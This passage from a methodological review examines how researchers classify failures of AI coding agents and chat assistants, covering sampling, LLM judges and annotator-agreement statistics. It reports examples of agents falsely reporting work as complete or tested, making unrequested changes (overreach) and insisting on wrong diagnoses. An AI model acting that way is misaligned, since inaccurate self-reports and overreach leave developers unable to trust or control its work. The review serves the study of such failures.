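| Must-not violation | Symptom: developer constraint violation |
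| Signature mismatch | Symptom: faulty implementation; cause: often context loss |
| Cross-turn inconsistency | Symptom: wrong project diagnosis if the false claim is about code; cause: context loss |
| Partial functionality breakdown | Symptom: faulty implementation; outcome: usually reversible damage |
| Code rollback | Symptom: faulty implementation; cause: context loss |
| Repetitive response | No clear match; misread developer intent in some cases |

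Each match also requires a complaint from the developer, which the interaction smells don't.

In the four-axis scheme, faulty implementation covers both a login page that never worked and one that broke when the agent changed something else. Zhang and colleagues classify these separately, which is more useful than a single count of faulty code for a team deciding whether to rerun old tests after every change.

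Conversely, the interaction smells have no separate category for four of the seven symptoms: wrong project diagnosis, inaccurate self-reporting, overreach, and operational execution errors such as the PowerShell command. One or more of these symptoms appear in 23 to 47 percent of the misalignment episodes, depending on how much they overlap.

One wrong diagnosis involved a website on Netlify, a service that builds and publishes sites. The build had failed because of warnings in several files, including FareEstimator.js. The agent insisted that these files didn't exist in the current project and blamed outdated Netlify settings. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors in the same file.

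In one episode labeled inaccurate self-reporting, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that "task 211" was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, the program failed because a database column was missing. The label applies equally to an agent that skipped the checks and to one whose checks missed the column, so it doesn't imply that the agent lied. The published cause is "cannot determine".

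*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from a narrower set of cases, in which the user challenges a claim and the agent admits it was inaccurate or unsupported. These cases are clearer examples, but they leave out agents that stand by a false report. They may also include a few true reports, since language models sometimes back down when a user wrongly contradicts them.

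Users describe similar problems when asked about their experience. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegated work, has a category called "self-evaluation bias". In its example, an assistant judged that its new code matched the specification, apart from perhaps a minor naming issue. The user's tests showed that it had never implemented pagination and had ignored a setting the specification explicitly required.

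Developers also often step in when an agent overreaches. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51 percent of developers said they intervened because an agent changed more than they had requested, while 65 percent cited a misunderstood task or wrong direction and 34 percent cited a risky or destructive command.

Overreach can look much more frequent when it is measured without relying on user complaints. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for unrequested changes, found that agents left behind test or draft scripts nobody had asked for in up to 79 percent of runs on system tasks. Many developers would delete such a file without complaining.

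### Whether chat or the method explains the gap

Zhang and colleagues studied chat logs, so their list might lack these four categories because chat assistants can do less. An assistant that only writes text can't run a malformed command or change the wrong file, and it has fewer actions to misreport. If its reply contains too much code, the user can ignore the extra.

That probably explains why execution errors have no category. However, the other three problems all appear in Zhang and colleagues' own examples. In the first reply of the chessboard conversation, the assistant gave a false report of its own work, writing that the pawn had moved when its drawing showed the pawn on its original square. The assistant that called two Python methods undefined had misdiagnosed code that was in the conversation. The assistant playing DevBot overreached by rewriting a program that the user had only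 pasted in.

The list of smells includes these failures only when they conflict with an earlier turn, as the claim about the Python methods and the DevBot rewrite do. The false claim about the pawn came in the first turn, so it isn't included. Those three categories are therefore missing mostly because of the method.

The setting probably affects how common and how serious the problems are. Tang and colleagues don't count wrong predictions as inaccurate self-reporting. A chat assistant that says "this should fix it" is making a prediction, since it can't run the code on the user's computer, while an agent can run the tests and misreport the result. An agent also keeps a log of its actions that others can check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) translates an agent's plan, report and log into the same six action types and compares them.

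Labeling the public chat logs with Tang and colleagues' codebook would help settle the question. If overreach and false reports were rare in the logs, even among replies that users complained about, the setting would matter more than the chessboard and DevBot examples suggest.

### Taxonomies without a user

Other researchers classify failures from execution traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did on a set task, with no developer in the conversation. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven systems in which several language-model agents divide up a job. Working with six expert annotators, they studied more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. One group, "inter-agent misalignment", covers problems between agents rather than between an agent and a developer.

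Researchers can also date a failure more precisely from a trace than from a complaint. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The decisive error came at a median of about step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16.

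In one run, an agent tried to enter a project's folder in step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder, and the first error appeared in step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project's history. A developer's complaint would probably have started from that error, and an annotator who saw only the conversation might have blamed the save command.

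The drawback of this precision is that a benchmark's fixed task and tests replace the developer. A trace can show that an agent neglected a written requirement, but not that the developer wanted page links instead of infinite scroll, or how much effort the developer spent getting them.

A single list of failure types can also mix these questions when it is based on execution traces. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) sorts 1,100 failed runs into five exclusive types, with reviewers assigning each run the first type that matched. "Insufficient validation" comes before "wrong or incomplete fix" in their order, so if an agent submits a wrong fix and claims success without testing it properly, the run counts only as insufficient validation. The 32.9 percent of runs labeled as wrong or incomplete fixes therefore leave out some wrong fixes, and reversing the order would change the totals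 for the same runs.

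## Failures that users report and failures that leave no trace

The programmer in the refund example might never notice that the assistant's guess produced wrong totals, say thanks and close the window. Researchers who count a breakdown only if the user objects would find none in that transcript. Others have an outside reader, a person or a language model, judge the assistant's replies, which could reveal the error.

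Counting objections makes the most sense when only the user knows what a good reply would be. In the pagination episode, the infinite scroll worked, so an outside reader would have had little reason to mark a failure if the developer hadn't asked how to reach the next page. But counting objections misses failures that users fix by hand, silently give up on or don't notice.

An outside reader is most useful when the user has overlooked the fault, as with the refunds. But outside readers also raise false alarms, because they may judge the assistant by their own standards instead of the user's, and they usually can't see the rest of the project or what happened outside the chat.

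### Filtering out false alarms

Tang and colleagues count only objections, but they find them with a language model, so they also had to deal with false alarms. GPT-5.4 recorded each episode it found, with a description and supporting quotations. The researchers had told it to leave out poorly supported cases, but they still found two recurring kinds of unsupported claim when they checked 100 records. They added a second pass, in which the model judged whether each record's quotations supported its description. This pass kept 16,118 of the 29,896 episodes, or 54 percent.

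| Why the second pass rejected a claim | Share of rejected claims |
|---|---|
| **The reader's own expectations** | **42.28%** |
| The agent supposedly misread the developer's intention, but the developer never objected | 19.60% |
| The agent did something unrequested, but the developer never objected | 14.97% |
| The agent worked in a style that the reader disliked, but the developer never objected | 4.25% |
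| The quotations don't match the description | 3.46% |
| **Facts missing from the log** | **57.72%** |
| The agent supposedly didn't do something, but the log may not show everything it did | 35.68% |
| The session ended before the agent could finish | 12.96% |
| The claim depends on facts about the project that the quotations don't show | 8.70% |
| The reader mistook a cut in the transcript, made by the researchers' software, for something the agent did | 0.38% |

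Some claims of failure rest on the reader's own expectations, typically that the agent "should have asked first" when the developer never expressed that preference. Others are made without all the facts. For example, a reader may claim that the agent promised to update a file and didn't, but many tools record file edits outside the chat, so the agent may have made the change.

Tang and colleagues tested the instructions without the detailed list of reasons, keeping only the general demand for evidence. The share of episodes that passed rose from 56 to 74 percent. They read 30 of the newly accepted episodes and judged 27 to be false alarms.

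Two experts then reviewed 200 of the episodes that had passed the full filter. Every quotation was genuine, and the experts judged 93 percent of the episodes to be real misalignments (95 percent confidence interval, 89 to 96). At that rate, about 1,100 of the 16,118 episodes are still false alarms.

To see how many episodes the method missed, annotators also rated its coverage of 30 sessions from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77. This rating covers only episodes with evidence in the log, so a session full of mistakes that nobody mentioned could still score 2.

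Some of the rejected claims may be true. For example, an agent that said it had updated a file may have left it unchanged, but the researchers couldn't tell from the log. The filter makes the remaining episodes more trustworthy but drops some real failures.

The missing failures also distort comparisons between categories, because developers report some kinds more readily than others. If $n_k$ is the true number of failures of kind $k$ and $r_k$ is the share that developers complain about, a perfect reader of the logs would find

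$$n_k \, r_k .$$

Tang and colleagues expect the reporting rate $r_k$ to be higher for broken constraints and overreach than for minor coding errors. In their data, constraint violations are 2.15 times as common as faulty implementations. If developers were 2.15 times as likely to report a constraint violation as a faulty implementation, the two kinds of failure would actually occur equally often. Nobody has measured these reporting rates.

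The filter may add to the imbalance. Three of its reasons for rejection require an objection from the developer, but none specifically covers cases where the agent broke an explicit instruction and the developer didn't complain. The prompt's general definition should exclude such cases, but some may have slipped through and raised the count of constraint violations.

### Frequent pushback in successful sessions

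Baumann and colleagues use a much broader notion of an objection in SWE-chat. For each user message, a language model read the preceding conversation and chose one of four labels:

- A correction redirects the agent, as in "you changed the wrong file".
- A rejection refuses the work without saying what to do instead, as in "undo that".
- A failure report tells the agent that something doesn't work, as in "it's still crashing".
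- Any other message, such as a new task or an ordinary question, doesn't count as pushback.

The 45.7 percent pushback rate in Claude Code sessions uses this definition, and it rises to 50.2 percent when interruptions are included. Both figures come from the revised version of September 2026. Tang and colleagues quote figures from the first release, in April, of 41 percent for pushback and 5 percent for interruptions. The revised collection has more than three times as many sessions and covers 707 repositories instead of 205. Its pushback rate stayed fairly stable from January to September, so the increase between the two versions is only weak evidence that users became less satisfied.

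The difference is also small compared with the possible labeling error. The researchers labeled messages with a small, inexpensive model, which agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. If the model was wrong just as often in the full collection, and always in the same direction, the true rate could be between about 25 and 67 percent. The evidence is good enough to say that users push back often, but not to distinguish 41 percent from 46.

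Pushback doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. The definition of a correction includes changes of requirements, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", even when the agent had just written those tests as instructed. Tang and colleagues would not count this message as a misalignment. They found only 5.1 misalignments per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, most of them from the first release of SWE-chat. The two studies' rates differ roughly ninefold, although their material largely overlaps. This is partly because several angry messages can belong to a single misalignment episode, and partly because the filter discards so many claims.

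Yet most of the sessions seem to have gone well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, gave 87.5 percent of them at least 50 points for success, and human annotators gave 88 of 100 sessions an average score of 50 or more.

A session can be rated highly even when the programmer pushes back often. The rating covers five things: whether the agent completed the user's requests, how the session ended, how efficiently the agent worked, the quality of the code and the user's experience. The rating instructions give heavy weight to the ending. If a programmer asks for a chart, rejects the first version, reports a crash in the second and then gets one that works, the session can still earn a good score despite two messages of pushback.

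Long sessions also contribute more turns than short ones. Suppose nine sessions have two turns each and no pushback, while a tenth has 82 turns and 46 cases of pushback. Users then pushed back in 46 percent of all turns, but in only one of the ten sessions. Real sessions are uneven in length too. SWE-chat averages almost 13 user messages per session, whereas the median in Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions was 5.

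The collection probably leaves out many of the worst sessions. The logging tool stores each session with the code the developer saves to the project, so if the developer abandons all of the agent's work, the log never reaches the collection. If 20 percent of all sessions were missing for this reason and each would have scored zero, the share of all sessions scoring at least 50 points would fall from 87.5 to 70 percent.

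### Evidence in the code

A developer who discards an agent's work without comment may still leave evidence in the project's history. Baumann and colleagues compared the lines that agents wrote with the code that developers eventually saved, leaving out sessions in which the agent contributed no saved code. Developers deleted about 30 percent of the agents' lines. In a manual check of 100 deleted passages, 92 didn't reappear in any form. Many deletions may have followed a failure that the developer never mentioned in the chat, though developers also delete test scripts and experiments that have served their purpose.

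Automatic checks can also find faults that developers keep. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on the project before and after each change. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 added lines in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the saved code, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all of it. Users pushed back at about the same rate in both kinds of session, so their objections did not reflect the difference.

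Semgrep also examines code from the outside, and it produces false alarms of its own. A third of its findings were about projects that refer to third-party automation code by a version name, which the code's owner can later point to different code. This is a recognized risk, but it may never cause harm.

### When the user says nothing

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for unreported failures in 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from WildChat, a public collection on many topics. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 63 percent of them as containing a failure. Of the conversations with a failure, 12 percent had only visible failures, which the user noticed and reacted to, 79 percent had only invisible ones, and 9 percent had both.

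The 79 percent share of invisible failures may be high partly because 63 percent of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. A user who never writes again can't object in the transcript. In conversations with more than one turn, the share drops to 50 percent. Programmers may also be more likely than other users to react to failures. Among the ten most common subject areas, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to expert users and to work that is easy to verify.

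Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, some of which resemble categories from the coding studies. In a "silent mismatch", the assistant competently answers a question the user didn't ask, and neither notices. Tang and colleagues would classify this as misread intent if the user complained. A "contradiction unravel" is much like a cross-turn inconsistency. In a "confidence trap", the assistant states something false with certainty and the user accepts it.

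The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends without the user reaching their goal or complaining. By contrast, Tang and colleagues reject a claim of failure when a session stops before the agent has finished, since the developer may simply have closed the program. A user who stops replying in a chat about code may have given up, or may have copied the code and found that it worked.

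The two models that Potts and Sudhof tested as judges had trouble with walkaways as well. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the transcripts directly, they agreed on whether a conversation was a walkaway only 49 percent of the time. Potts and Sudhof then had three models tag the transcripts for 63 simpler signals, such as a user's frustration or an assistant's contradiction of itself. When the judges received a short report of those tags instead of the transcript, their agreement on walkaways rose to 91 percent. But both judges worked from the same account of the conversation, so the higher figure shows that they apply the definitions consistently, not that the labels are correct. Potts and Sudhof don't report how often the labels match those of human annotators.

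They also tested newer models by having them answer 2,000 of the original one-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent for the old replies to less than 10 percent, and nearly all the remaining failures were invisible. The drop is informative, although Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own replies as well as those of other models. We can learn little about users from the high share of invisible failures, because each test ended with the model's reply, before anyone could react.

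### Asking the user afterwards

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked users for some of the information that transcripts lack. Over two weeks, college students used a browser extension to submit ChatGPT conversations of their choice. For each one, they stated its purpose, described how it had gone and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 194 conversations from 25 students. The average rating was 4.19, yet 45 of the conversations (about 23 percent) had failed to meet the student's goal.

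One student sent 16 follow-up messages in a conversation and gave a rating of 4. Nothing in the transcript pointed to a failure, but the student wrote in a note that the replies were inaccurate "about 10% of the time". Students also used notes to explain why a conversation ended. One stopped after a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting", and another, who had wanted help with data analysis, wrote the code without the assistant. Other researchers have to guess at such walkaways and silent fixes.

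Ojewale and colleagues conclude that most failures become clear only when the transcript is read alongside the user's note. The examples support this, but the study doesn't measure how many more failures the annotators found because of the notes. The annotators read each note before the transcript and counted a failure only if the note or the rating indicated one. Measuring the notes' benefit would require a second group of annotators to judge the same transcripts without them.

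The notes also omit mistakes that the students overlooked. Ojewale and colleagues found factual errors in seven conversations and consider that a minimum. A note on the refund example would probably have recorded a success.

Researchers who have only transcripts can look for signs of difficulty in what users do. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) looked for repeated requests and requests for clarification in more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health. But they cite earlier research in which people sometimes restated a request without any apparent misunderstanding. The students' reports also suggest that a follow-up is only a weak sign of trouble. Conversations with at least one follow-up failed 30 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent of those without any, so most conversations with follow-ups still succeeded.

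### Friction and its source

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a still broader test to 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. The conversations cover many kinds of work but exclude sessions with Claude Code. A language model flagged 49.7 percent of them as containing some friction, breakdown, difficulty or misalignment. The definition includes incorrect output and unmet expectations, but also repeated rounds of clarification. The model could therefore flag a conversation because the assistant sensibly asked several questions about the streaming client.

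This figure and the 50.2 percent from SWE-chat are close but measure different things. Baumann and colleagues count turns in which the user pushed back or interrupted, while Shao and colleagues count whole conversations in which a model identified any kind of difficulty.

Friction was often productive, which Shao and colleagues define as bringing clarification, deeper understanding or improved output. It was productive in 81.5 percent of cases where users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8 percent of cases where they corrected a factual error. Software debugging was among the topics where friction was both common and often productive, which is consistent with coding sessions that succeed through repeated correction.

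For each flagged conversation, the model also described the main source of the friction. Its instructions suggested the user (for example, a request with missing details), the AI (for example, an invented fact), or both. Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing conversations without revealing them to researchers, then grouped similar descriptions. The source was the user in 19.4 percent of cases, the AI in 38.6 percent and both in 42.0 percent. When it was both, a vague request typically led the AI to misinterpret what the user wanted.

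Vague requests alone account for 18.8 percent of the friction. If cases attributed to both sides are included, they may play a part in as much as 61 percent. Tang and colleagues attribute only about 15 percent of misalignments to underspecified instructions. Coding agents can look up missing details in the project, which may explain some of the difference. Tang and colleagues also allowed "cannot determine" as a cause. Shao and colleagues didn't give the model that option for conversations with friction, so it had to assign responsibility even when the evidence was weak.

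The check on these labels was also limited. For each question, the researchers labeled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with a model's. The model was right 56 percent of the time at first, and they reworded the questions until it got all ten right. They didn't measure its accuracy on other conversations, and they couldn't check its answers against the Claude.ai transcripts because of the privacy rules.

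## Building categories from transcripts and checking that annotators agree

Researchers who classify breakdowns have to choose which transcripts to read, settle on a set of categories and check that different readers apply them the same way. These steps all affect the rates they report. Zhang and colleagues derived the nine interaction smells by reading 378 conversations from an initial set of two million public ones.

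### From two million conversations to 378

The conversations come from two collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their transcripts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) covers 25 models. Its users chatted on a demonstration page for Vicuna, an early open chatbot, or on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models.

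| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Combine the two collections | About 2 million conversations |
| Keep conversations that match a list of programming-language terms | 60,949 conversations |
| Split them by topic with a language model | 81,366 pieces |
| Apply the language filter again | 66,371 pieces, of which 19,507 have more than one turn |
| Take a sample of the multi-turn pieces | 378 |

LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied 80 percent of the 60,949 conversations. It dates from April to August 2023, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes its contents as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. Someone who asks for a sorting function to compare models has less reason to correct a bad answer than someone who needs the function. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves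 and colleagues (2025) considered both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat but used only WildChat, because its interface seemed closer to ordinary use.

The language filter looked for the names, abbreviations and file extensions of 20 popular programming languages and kept only 12,198 WildChat conversations. O'Brien and colleagues searched WildChat for blocks of code instead and found 90,290 conversations, including 23,382 with a block labeled as Python. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of the security of code in WildChat, counted 82,843 conversations with code.

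A search of the full text for "Python" should have found all 23,382 of those conversations, so Zhang and colleagues probably searched only part of the text or part of the collection, but they don't say which. If they searched only the users' messages, for instance, the sample would favor users who name their programming language, and those users may also write more complete requests.

Many conversations jump between subjects, so the team had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, split them into single-topic pieces. Two annotators compared 383 pieces with the original conversations and judged 92 percent correct. They checked whether each piece kept to a single topic, but not whether it still contained every instruction that applied to it.

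Suppose a user writes "all my code has to run on Python 2" while working on a web page, then turns to a spreadsheet problem. If the transcript is cut between the two tasks, the spreadsheet piece lacks the rule, and an annotator would accept a reply that breaks it. Seven of the nine subtypes depend on earlier turns, so cuts like this can hide failures.

### Sorting the turns

Card sorting is a way of building categories from examples. Researchers write each example on a card and put similar cards together in piles. In an open sort, they name the piles only after seeing what is in them. In a closed sort, they choose the categories beforehand, perhaps from a theory.

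Two people can sort the same cards into different piles. One might put the pandas rewrite with a reply that ignored a required file format and name the pile "broken instructions", while the other might put it with other code that fails on the user's server.

Zhang and colleagues used an open card sort in which each card represented one turn and could have several labels. Four experts, each with a doctorate and more than ten years of development experience, sorted the turns of 80 conversations. They worked in two groups and discussed disagreements until they agreed. Four graduate students then used the experts' categories to label the other 298 conversations. The students could propose new categories to the experts, but the team added none at this stage.

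The December 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues reports the same filtering steps, sample size and division into 80 and 298 conversations. In that study, each card held a whole conversation, and the annotators classified the type of task, what the user wanted and how the turns depended on one another. Reusing a sample saves work, but it means that the two papers don't provide independent evidence, because any distortion from the filter or the topic splitting would affect both.

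### Seven types in the methods, nine in the results

According to the methods section of the 2026 paper, the sorting produced "two primary categories and seven specific types". The two categories are contextual decay and evolutionary regression. The seven types are non-progressive response, history constraint violation, regressive update, global contextual drift, nominal adaptation, intra-response contradiction and reference disconnection. The next section presents the three categories and nine subtypes without mentioning the change.

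The old type "non-progressive response" seems to have become "repetitive response", and "history constraint violation" may have been split into "must-do omission" and "must-not violation". None of the seven old names seems to cover ambiguous or incomplete requests, so the category "user intent quality" may have been added later.

The change makes the published percentages hard to judge. The students' agreement score of 0.82 (on a scale explained below) appears in the account of the seven types. Somebody must have relabeled or regrouped the turns to get percentages for nine, but Zhang and colleagues don't say who did this or how well the annotators agreed. It's also possible that the team forgot to update the methods text.

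The paper's discussion of its limitations gives a different account of who coded the data, with no mention of the four experts or the four students. In this account, two authors coded the conversations independently, a senior researcher settled their disagreements, and the agreement score was 0.78. These three researchers may have done the relabeling, or the account may describe the original sort inaccurately. The published examples still show what each of the nine labels means, but readers can't tell how reliably anyone applied the labels.

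### What a sample of 378 can support

Zhang and colleagues chose the sample size for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The usual formula is

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2},$$

where $e$ is the margin, $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, and $p$ is the share to be estimated. Researchers normally set $p$ to 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample. This gives about 384 conversations, and a correction for the limited pool of 19,507 reduces it to about 377.

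If the team drew the sample at random and half of the conversations contained a smell, the share in the whole pool would probably be between 45 and 55 percent. This margin doesn't account for labeling errors or for how well the pool represents programmers' conversations in general.

A 5-point margin is also of little use for a rare type. If a type occurs in 1 percent of conversations, a sample of 378 should contain about four examples. Finding four would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.7 percent.

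Rare types may also be missing from the sample altogether. If a type occurs in a share $q$ of conversations, the chance that none of $n$ randomly chosen conversations contains it is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

A type that occurs in 1 percent of conversations has a $0.99^{80}$, or 45 percent, chance of being absent from the 80 conversations the experts sorted. If there were three such types, occurring independently, the experts would miss at least one 83 percent of the time. In the full sample of 378 conversations, the chance of missing a given one of these types falls to $0.99^{378}$, or about 2 percent. But a type that occurs in one conversation in 500 still has a 47 percent chance of being absent from the full sample.

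The students' 298 conversations had about a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of a type that occurs in 1 percent of conversations. But the students may not have recognized a new type when it appeared, because they worked from a list of existing labels and it's easy to put an unfamiliar problem under the nearest one. The lack of new categories in the second stage is therefore only modest evidence that the experts' list was complete.

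### Revising a codebook with a model's labels

Tang and colleagues developed their symptom and cause categories over three rounds. In the first, two researchers independently coded 100 of the records that had passed the evidence filter, then combined their categories into a codebook. The symptom and cause lists each had a place for cases that didn't fit. GPT-5.4 then used the draft codebook to label all the records, and the researchers reviewed ten from each subcategory to see which definitions needed changing.

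In the second round, they clarified or renamed four subcategories. In the third round, they merged "inconsistent instruction", which applied to only 0.11 percent of records, into "underspecified instruction". They then found nothing else that needed revision and stopped.

The model's provisional labels make rare categories much easier to study. A category that makes up 0.11 percent of the 16,118 records has about 18 cases, and a random sample of 100 records would miss all of them about 90 percent of the time. By asking for ten records from each subcategory, the researchers could examine rare and common ones equally closely.

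But the model can find examples only of categories that somebody has already described. It may put a new kind of failure in an existing category, and a review of ten records could easily miss the mistake. Even if a quarter of the records in a subcategory belonged elsewhere, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6 percent of the time. The catch-all symptom category contained about 55 records, which suggests either that the list covers nearly everything or that the model seldom used the catch-all when a case didn't fit the other categories.

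The researchers also worked from GPT-5.4's records of the episodes. If a record misrepresented what the developer wanted, two annotators reading it could agree on the wrong label.

### Agreement by chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can be misleading because annotators sometimes agree by chance. If two people each mark one turn in a hundred as a code rollback at random, they will agree on about 98 percent of turns, because both leave nearly all of them unmarked.

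Cohen's kappa, written $\kappa$, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The following invented example shows how much the result depends on how common a label is. Two annotators decide whether a label applies to each of 100 turns, once with a label that fits about half the turns and once with a rare one.

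| | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators apply it | 48 | 1 |
| Neither applies it | 48 | 95 |
| Only the first applies it | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second applies it | 2 | 2 |
| Observed agreement, $p_o$ | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance, $p_e$ | 50% | 94.18% |
| $\kappa$ | 0.92 | 0.31 |

For the common label, each annotator marks 50 of the 100 turns, so chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. For the rare label, each marks three, so chance agreement is $0.03^2 + 0.97^2 = 0.9418$, which leaves little room for improvement:

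$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.9418}{1 - 0.9418} \approx 0.31.$$

On a widely used verbal scale, which *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reproduces, 0.92 counts as "almost perfect" and 0.31 as "fair".

Statisticians disagree about whether the low score is a flaw. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarizes the dispute. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if the annotators had made every one of them at random. Kraemer and others reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when nearly all the cases are alike.

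The low score seems fair for a researcher who wants to count the rare label. At least one of the two annotators applied the label to each of five turns, but both applied it to only one of them. Most of the 96 percent agreement comes from turns to which neither annotator applied the label.

Gwet's own measure, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives the rare label about 0.96. But Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that AC1 can be positive even when annotators assign a rare label independently and at random. Two people who each marked three turns in a hundred at random would score about 0.94 on average. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement and how often annotators used each label.

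Multi-label coding complicates the calculation further, because Cohen's kappa assumes each annotator gives each item exactly one label. Suppose one annotator labels the slide episode "misread developer intent", and another labels it both "misread developer intent" and "self-initiated overreach". If only identical sets count as agreement, they disagree completely. If each of the eight symptom labels, including the catch-all, is a separate yes-or-no decision, they agree on seven out of eight, or 87.5 percent, but six of those seven are labels neither annotator used.

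Menzner and Leidner illustrate the problem with the drawing that can look like either a rabbit or a duck. People may argue about which of the two it shows, but they agree that it shows no other animal. Adding irrelevant animals to the list of options would raise the agreement score without settling the argument.

Zhang and colleagues allowed several labels per turn and report Cohen's kappa, but they don't explain how they adapted it. If they calculated kappa for each type and averaged the results, one type could be very unreliable despite the score of 0.82, since six types at 0.90 and a seventh at 0.34 would give the same average. They also don't say whether the experts' score, given as "0.78 or greater", was calculated before or after the experts discussed and resolved their disagreements.

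### Checking a language model's labels against people's

Tang and colleagues had two researchers independently label 100 records, then discuss the differences and agree on a reference label for each. The LLM judge's accuracy is the share of its labels that match the reference. For symptoms and causes, where a record can have several labels, only an identical set counts as a match.

| What the annotators judged | Agreement between the two people | Accuracy of the LLM judge |
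|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cause | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Severity of damage | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Where the damage occurred | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Whether the episode was resolved | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Who resolved it | 0.85 | 0.88 |

All of these figures are plain agreement, not kappa. Tang and colleagues chose plain agreement because a very uneven mix of labels can lower kappa even when annotators usually agree, but the same unevenness raises plain agreement. In the original 100 records, 14 episodes seem to have counted as resolved. If each annotator marked about that many as resolved, they would agree 76 percent of the time by chance, and an observed agreement of 0.92 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.67, which is still respectable but much less impressive. Reporting both measures would have shown readers the difference.

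The table's first column compares two people with each other, while the second compares the judge with a settled answer, so the table doesn't show that the judge is generally more reliable than people. If the reference label was always one of the two original labels, the people averaged about 90 percent accuracy on symptoms, 83 percent on causes and 86 percent on severity, because both were right when they agreed and one was right when they didn't. The judge scored 84 percent on symptoms, 72 percent on causes and 64 percent on severity. This comparison favors the people, who set the reference themselves, but the gap on severity is large.

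That gap affects one of the study's main results. The judge classified 90.50 percent of all episodes as causing only extra effort or lost trust. If it used that label about as often in the test sample, where its accuracy was 64 percent, the researchers applied the label to at most about 74 of the 100 records. In the other records, they may have found damage, no negative effect, or no visible outcome.

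To test how much the labels depend on the choice of model, Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 label a set of episodes that GPT-5.4 had already extracted. The two models agreed on the cause in 60 percent of cases and on severity in 68 percent, roughly as often as the two human annotators did. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that these judgments are hard for both people and models.

They had originally asked for all the labels in a single prompt. As another check, they reran 500 episodes with a separate prompt for each kind of label. The cause labels matched the original ones in only 61 percent of cases, so splitting the prompt altered them about as often as changing the model did.

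In SWE-chat, by contrast, the labels' low accuracy has more to do with the model. Baumann and colleagues had two people refine the codebook until they agreed on ten examples of each task, then label 90 more independently. They agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94.4 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.888, so people find this judgment fairly easy. The model that labeled the full collection was only 79 percent accurate. GPT-5.4 reached 83 percent but cost much more, because every judgment required the whole preceding conversation.

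These accuracy figures may be slightly too high. For each task, Baumann and colleagues tried 9 to 11 models with two to four versions of the prompt, and tested them all on the same 100 examples. With so many candidates, a high score may partly reflect luck. A new set of labeled examples would give a fairer estimate of the chosen model's accuracy.

Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on rare labels. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models on 30 conversations, checking each for eight possible misconceptions, for a total of 240 yes-or-no decisions. A majority of the human annotators had said yes in 23 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 95 percent of the decisions but missed 11 of the 23. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 96 percent and missed only four.

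They chose Opus, but the test had missed a systematic error. One category covered users who seemed to think the assistant could read web pages. Opus didn't apply it when a user supplied a link without explicitly telling the assistant to open it, although the researchers meant to include such cases. They noticed this only when they began reviewing the labeled conversations by hand. After they corrected the prompt, Opus added the label to 105 conversations and removed it from 14.

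Zhang and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to help label the simulated conversations in which they compared six assistants. They say they validated its accuracy on a benchmark but don't report the result. They also reviewed unusual data points by hand, which can catch an implausible rate for one assistant but not a mistake the model makes equally often for all six.

### High agreement and good categories

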